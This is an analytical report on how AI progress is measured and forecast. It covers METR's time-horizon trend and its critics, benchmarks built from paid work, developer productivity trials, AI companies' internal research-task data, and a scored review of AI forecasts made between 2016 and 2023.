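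METR expects an error in the opposite direction because the people it hires are seeing a task for the first time, whereas an employee usually knows the project already and would finish sooner. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. A third error comes from averaging only successful attempts. People who give up might have needed much longer, and leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter.

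*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated the size of some of these errors. Its pseudonymous author had AI write nearly all the code, but the code is public. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's sample differed in speed from other experts as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

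The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all tasks took people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the latest models would have improved more than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

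Witkin's criticism of the sample doesn't justify his conclusion that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. A biased sample would have little effect on the measured rate of improvement unless the bias changed with the length of the task. The criticism is much stronger against claims about a single model, such as that it can do exactly a week of work.

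In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care with which METR had built the tasks, but objected to the premise that the time a person needs is a good measure of difficulty for a machine. Fithian's analysis gives them some support, because a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. But over most of the range, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so human time is a rough but not arbitrary measure of difficulty.

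### The 50% bar

Responding to the Mythos result, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low standard because the main weakness of these systems is reliability. He notes that even if a model has reached the top of METR's scale at 50%, it still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and any faults in those tasks could distort the result. Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve, for example, reaches 99% at a task length of about seven seconds. If 2% of such tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

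METR can't measure high reliability, but that doesn't make the 50% horizon a better guide to dependable work. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months and this gap stays the same, models would take about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. The difference matters most to users who can't easily check the result.

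### Tidy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Witkin's other main objection, for which he quotes METR's own paper, is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score each result, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks punish a single mistake severely. Marcus adds that a software engineer's job may involve projects that last months or years, and that the chart is about software, not intelligence in general.

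METR accepts most of this. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their results fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In one such study, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week on METR's tasks could have one of only minutes on another kind of work.

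OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from this kind of company data that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice.

For the November update, METR added tests of judgment that are closer to the decisions researchers make. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research. This requires deciding which ability is worth measuring, inventing tasks that isolate it, and foreseeing how a model might pass without having the ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

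The designs have nevertheless improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently clear this bar without being useful to METR, since none of them was. The result also depends on how demanding the judges are. METR's study of software patches showed that good human work also fails some reviews, so a fair test would compare how often the same judges find AI designs and human proposals useful.

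The second test asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. A philosophical argument can reach a plausible conclusion through bad reasoning, so knowing the usual answer is not enough to score it well. Philosophers also disagree with each other, so the correct score is harder to establish than whether a program compiles, and a low result could partly reflect a difference in taste.

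These findings matter because developers train models largely on problems that can be checked automatically. If the resulting skill carries over fully to problems that can't, the time horizon is a reasonable guide to both kinds, though progress on the second kind comes later. If it carries over poorly, models could complete month-long programming tasks and still choose bad research projects. The rise from clearly below the bar to borderline above it suggests that some of the skill carries over, but two tests aren't enough to show how much, or how fast the gap is closing.

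Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI evaluations, welcomed the new tests. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and said that understanding this more fully will take much more research. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can add a longer programming task and have a computer score thousands of attempts, but for a test of judgment it needs experts to read every answer.

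### Comparing the cost of AI and human work

METR has also tried a measure that gives credit for partial progress. The time horizon treats each attempt as a success or a failure, but in research any improvement may be worth having, depending on its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones. The costs include human labour, AI use and computing power for experiments.

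Suppose people improve a product by 1% for every $2,500 they spend. An agent improves it by 1% with its first $1,000, but by only another 0.2 percentage points with the next $2,000. People and the agent both achieve a 1.2% improvement with $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and the test, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the volunteers' time had gone into failed ideas, which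 are easy to leave out of an estimate.

Six models started from the March 2026 record, which volunteers had already optimised heavily, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Closer checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be integrated in principle, but that many weren't very original.

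The Decoder calls these results underwhelming, and a gain of 1.5% is small next to the volunteers' 33-fold improvement. However, the best agent was a better investment than human work for budgets up to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of work, or nearly three working days, at METR's assumed wage. Above that, spending the money on people brought better results. Those 22 hours are of the same order of magnitude as the time horizons METR measured in spring 2026, but on a harder kind of problem, where the easy improvements had already been made. The test covers a single contest and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

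## Performance in real work

Researchers wrote or adapted the tasks in most of the tests described so far. A few groups have instead collected assignments that clients or employers paid for, and others have studied developers and researchers who use AI in their own jobs. The results conflict. In late 2025, professionals rated GPT-5's work at least as good as an expert's on 39% of the assignments in one collection, but reviewers would have accepted its work on fewer than 2% of those in another. A year later, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, far fewer than METR's time horizons would lead one to expect.

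### Tests built from paid work

GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A model might have to produce a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan, often from a folder of reference files. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete a task. Another professional in the same occupation compares the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

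A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. GPT-4o scored about 12%, GPT-5 39% and Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, 48%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. A model that matches experts would score slightly above 50% because ties count as successes. If a tenth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good experts would each score 55%. The score also doesn't reflect how bad the losing work is, so a report that loses because it is slightly clumsy counts the same as one that loses because it contains an invented figure.

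The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated product videos, architectural plans and small games. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

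| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Reviewer's question | Which version is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

The type of work explains more of this gap than the grading rules do, since both tests compare the model's work with a professional's. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D models, and the agent has to produce several files that fit together and check how the result looks or sounds. The agent's few successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, written reports and data visualisation. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, 36% incomplete work and 18% corrupt or unusable files, and some projects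 failed in more than one way. The projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, so errors have more chances to accumulate, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

At launch, scores on the Remote Labor Index were too close together to rank models well. Manus completed six projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 five each, and GPT-5 four. Claude Opus 4.5 later completed nine, or 3.75%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two tests than for judging what AI can do in late 2026.

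GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam in November 2026. Fable's score leaves out nine tasks, but they probably don't explain the lead. Assuming Fable passed half of the other 113, Astra would still lead by 1.8 points if Fable passed all nine, and by 9.2 points if it failed them all. A lead on this exam doesn't show that an employer would accept the work, and neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in Hong's test.

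### Experiments with software developers

METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. They did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

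The slowdown METR measured is now mainly of historical interest. The sample was small, the tools are obsolete, and developers who know a large project well have the least to gain from help. The gap between what the developers believed about their own speed and what METR measured still matters, because most later evidence about productivity comes from asking people.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its data were unreliable. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.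 Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that developers also withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. If AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and has no effect on the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if developers withhold 30 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up, because they refuse to risk having to do them by hand, the measured saving will be only 14%. METR therefore thinks the real gain was probably larger than its data show, but it can't determine from the trial how much larger. Randomized trials also need people who are willing to work without AI, and these people become less typical as the tools improve.

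In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. That trial found a slowdown in the period the 1.3 estimate refers to. This is a reason to doubt both the 1.3 and the 2, although the trial and the survey don't directly contradict each other, because they involved different people and different questions.

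Data on finished software avoid the problem of self-reports. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. Before releasing a program, a team still has to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result, so unfinished work accumulates at those stages if AI speeds up only the coding. Releases aren't a perfect measure, since a team may put more improvements into each one, but users would probably have downloaded more software if they had found it much better.

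### AI's share of company code

AI companies often cite how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's share passed 80% in May 2026, though Tom's Hardware notes that this and the company's other figures are self-reported and unaudited. The share is a poor measure of productivity because AI can write all the code for a change without saving any time, as when an engineer spends an hour explaining and reviewing a change that would have taken an hour to type.

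Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, the increase implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled under all the standard economic models he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree.

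A simple model shows how the argument works. Economists often represent output as

output = C^a × N^(1−a)

where C is the amount of coding, N is the amount of all other work, and a is the weight of coding. With eight times as much coding, the same amount of other work and a equal to one half, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If much of the extra code is padding and the useful amount has only tripled, the gain falls to about 1.7. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the quality of the code, and the number of lines provides no information about quality.

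In one of Anthropic's more research-like internal tests, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The best agent gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT code, which was already highly optimised, so such gains depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

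### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of what agents do inside an AI company. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The results leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which probably favours work with a clear result. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

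The November report gives rates for success without help. From March to October 2026 they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI. The rates varied much more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report:

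| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run watches a stream of measurements and reports anything unusual. Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. It has to work with a large existing system and waste very little computing power. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists figures for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

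Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, the average can rise even if the models don't improve. Suppose an agent does only monitoring and inference code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of its tasks, its average success rate rises from 36% to 47%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The September report had found notable growth in technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. It also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the average. The rise from 23% to 46% is too large to dismiss, but the improvement due to better models could be smaller or larger than 23 points.

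OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October the median researcher's use would have cost a customer $2,400 a day, the price of 16 hours of work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for NanoGPT. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These answers are hypothetical choices by people at a company that sells the product, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from measured results.

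The researchers were more cautious about crediting AI with ideas. Those who worked on pretraining attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still attributed every idea they named to people. Some complained that agents lack taste in research and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

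Outside OpenAI, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two projects is a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the outcome fits OpenAI staff's description of agents that can carry out a study more reliably than they can decide what would make it convincing.

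### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers, held about 15 interviews and examined records of benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

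Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

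That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in METR's choice of method. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also acknowledged that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

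METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall rate has doubled and the contributions add up, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration. Their result doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and smaller experiments.

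In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, research might not speed up as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run, and it may fail. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

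Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

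The investigation also showed how much outsiders' knowledge of AI progress depends on what a company publishes. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

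### How far benchmark horizons exceed internal ones

Ramez Naam bases his criticism of METR's chart on estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a chart like OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses Epoch Capabilities Index scores to estimate the time horizons METR would find for comparable models, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing.

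OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If the middle of each group of tasks is about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's type of curve can be drawn through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

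The October value agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's data and two points are very few for fitting a curve. The table also shows that his conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose. Over seven months, the internal horizon hardly changed at 80% success, while at 50% it doubled every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. The gap between the internal horizon and METR's would have grown about threefold at 80% but only 1.5-fold at 50%. The 80% values are also less certain because they are far below two hours, where these data begin.

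The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, but these are extrapolated from the index, not measured. In its November update, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If Astra's success curve is as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's was, its 80% horizon is just under four hours, or 14 times OpenAI's internal figure. If its 80% horizon is instead a fifth of its 50% horizon, or about eight hours, the ratio is 30.

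METR and the companies may also be measuring human time differently, since METR times people who are new to a project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. OpenAI could therefore count a five-hour METR task as less than an hour, if its estimates refer to its own researchers. Naam accepts that familiarity could make up to a tenfold difference, which would reduce his ratios to 3.3 and 4.1. With the lower estimate of Astra's 80% horizon, familiarity could account for the entire gap, but it explains none of the gap if the companies' estimates refer to a capable outsider.

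Some of the internal failures also result from ambiguous instructions, requests that turn out to be impossible, and broken tools, rather than from the agent's lack of ability. METR removes such faults from its tasks where it can. OpenAI's October success rates imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 10% of the tasks were impossible because of such faults, the horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes, and if 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and he thinks the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. An employer may still reasonably prefer the lower figure, because real work includes ambiguous requests and broken tools.

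Researchers' choice of tasks affects the measured growth rate as well as the level. When agents improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the agents become much more capable. A growing share of monitoring tasks would have the opposite effect. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks, and OpenAI could do the same by running new models on a fixed sample of its researchers' old requests.

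Naam is right that METR's horizon doesn't tell a manager how long a task an agent can reliably finish in her company. His ratios are much weaker evidence that METR has mismeasured progress, because differences in how familiar people were with the tasks could alone explain most of them. An unaided horizon of 16 minutes also understates how useful the agents are to people who supervise them. A researcher who corrects an agent twice during a six-hour task may still save most of a working day, even though that task counts as a failure in OpenAI's unaided success rate.

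## Forecasts made between 2016 and 2023, and their outcomes

Most people who forecast AI progress between 2016 and 2023 expected AI to improve more slowly at mathematics, programming and written language than it did. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. However, forecasters tended to overestimate the speed of progress in robotics and computer games.

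### How a forecast is made and scored

A forecast needs an event, a deadline and a rule, called the resolution criterion, for deciding whether the event happened. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark, organisers often ask for several percentiles. A forecaster who gives 40% as the 5th percentile and 80% as the 95th has stated a 90% interval, and the true value should fall inside such intervals nine times out of ten.

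The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which works as a penalty:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance and answers 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she answers 100% instead, it worsens to 0.30.

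*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes how tournaments use Brier scores to identify superforecasters, the roughly 1.5% of volunteer participants who consistently outperform the others. They built their record on well-defined questions, which the paper contrasts with messy real situations.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the August 2021 forecasts through the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains contest problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. The fourth benchmark, a version of CIFAR-10, tests whether a system still classifies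 small photographs correctly after an attacker has altered their pixels to cause mistakes.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust image recognition | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robust image recognition was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this combination worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than safety.

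Low pay and software limits may partly explain the forecasters' errors. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for four yearly deadlines and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per participant per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits, and Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

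Timing made the MATH error look larger. Google's Minerva model set the record on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later. Later results show that the forecasters still underestimated the trend. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%, and *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, recorded a final result of 94.8% at the start of 2025.

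Steinhardt reviewed the second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, although combining two published techniques would already have given about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to revise their predictions, but the actual score was still far outside their final range.

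*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this contest that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Results on two benchmarks are weak evidence for ranking forecasters. Steinhardt also notes that his earlier low opinion of experts came from casual conversations, whereas the later forecasts were formal and carried small rewards.

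### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged superforecaster and expert groups, and participants debated again before submitting final forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

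The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. It gives the average probability each of the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row refers to the gold-medal standard that AI systems reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

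| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier penalty is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns suggests the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This overstates the experts' advantage because the four outcomes are not independent, since one general advance in language models could have raised them all.

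Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

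Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that continued the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the program.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed for years about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, according to the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

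When the event happened, Christiano's penalty was (0.08 − 1)², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky's was (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71. Yudkowsky did better, although he had also thought the event unlikely. Both did much worse than a 50% forecast, which would have received a penalty of 0.25.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the outcome should shift someone's opinion between the two forecasters' views. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the ratio is at least two. Someone who had thought their views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about 67% to 33%. Christiano had agreed in advance to concede one "bit" of credit, a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour. He had also written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, a much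 bigger change than one would expect from such a small bet.

The rules in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave no partial credit and required the system to submit a single proof for each problem. The 2025 systems met the threshold with five complete solutions.

Such rules also mattered for another of Christiano's forecasts. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He defined this as problem 6, except in some cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, which only five students had managed, but not problem 3. The 2025 systems failed problem 6, so Christiano was right under his rule, though with simpler wording he would probably have been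 wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems had perfect scores in 2026.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions from 2016, so the results show how opinion changed. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all of them with 2,778 respondents.

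The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. They also ask when machines will be able to do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, gives the dates by which researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%:

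| Survey taken in | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Neither date alone is therefore a good guide to what researchers believe. The change over time is more informative because the questions stayed nearly the same. The date for every task moved 17 years closer between 2022 and 2024, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

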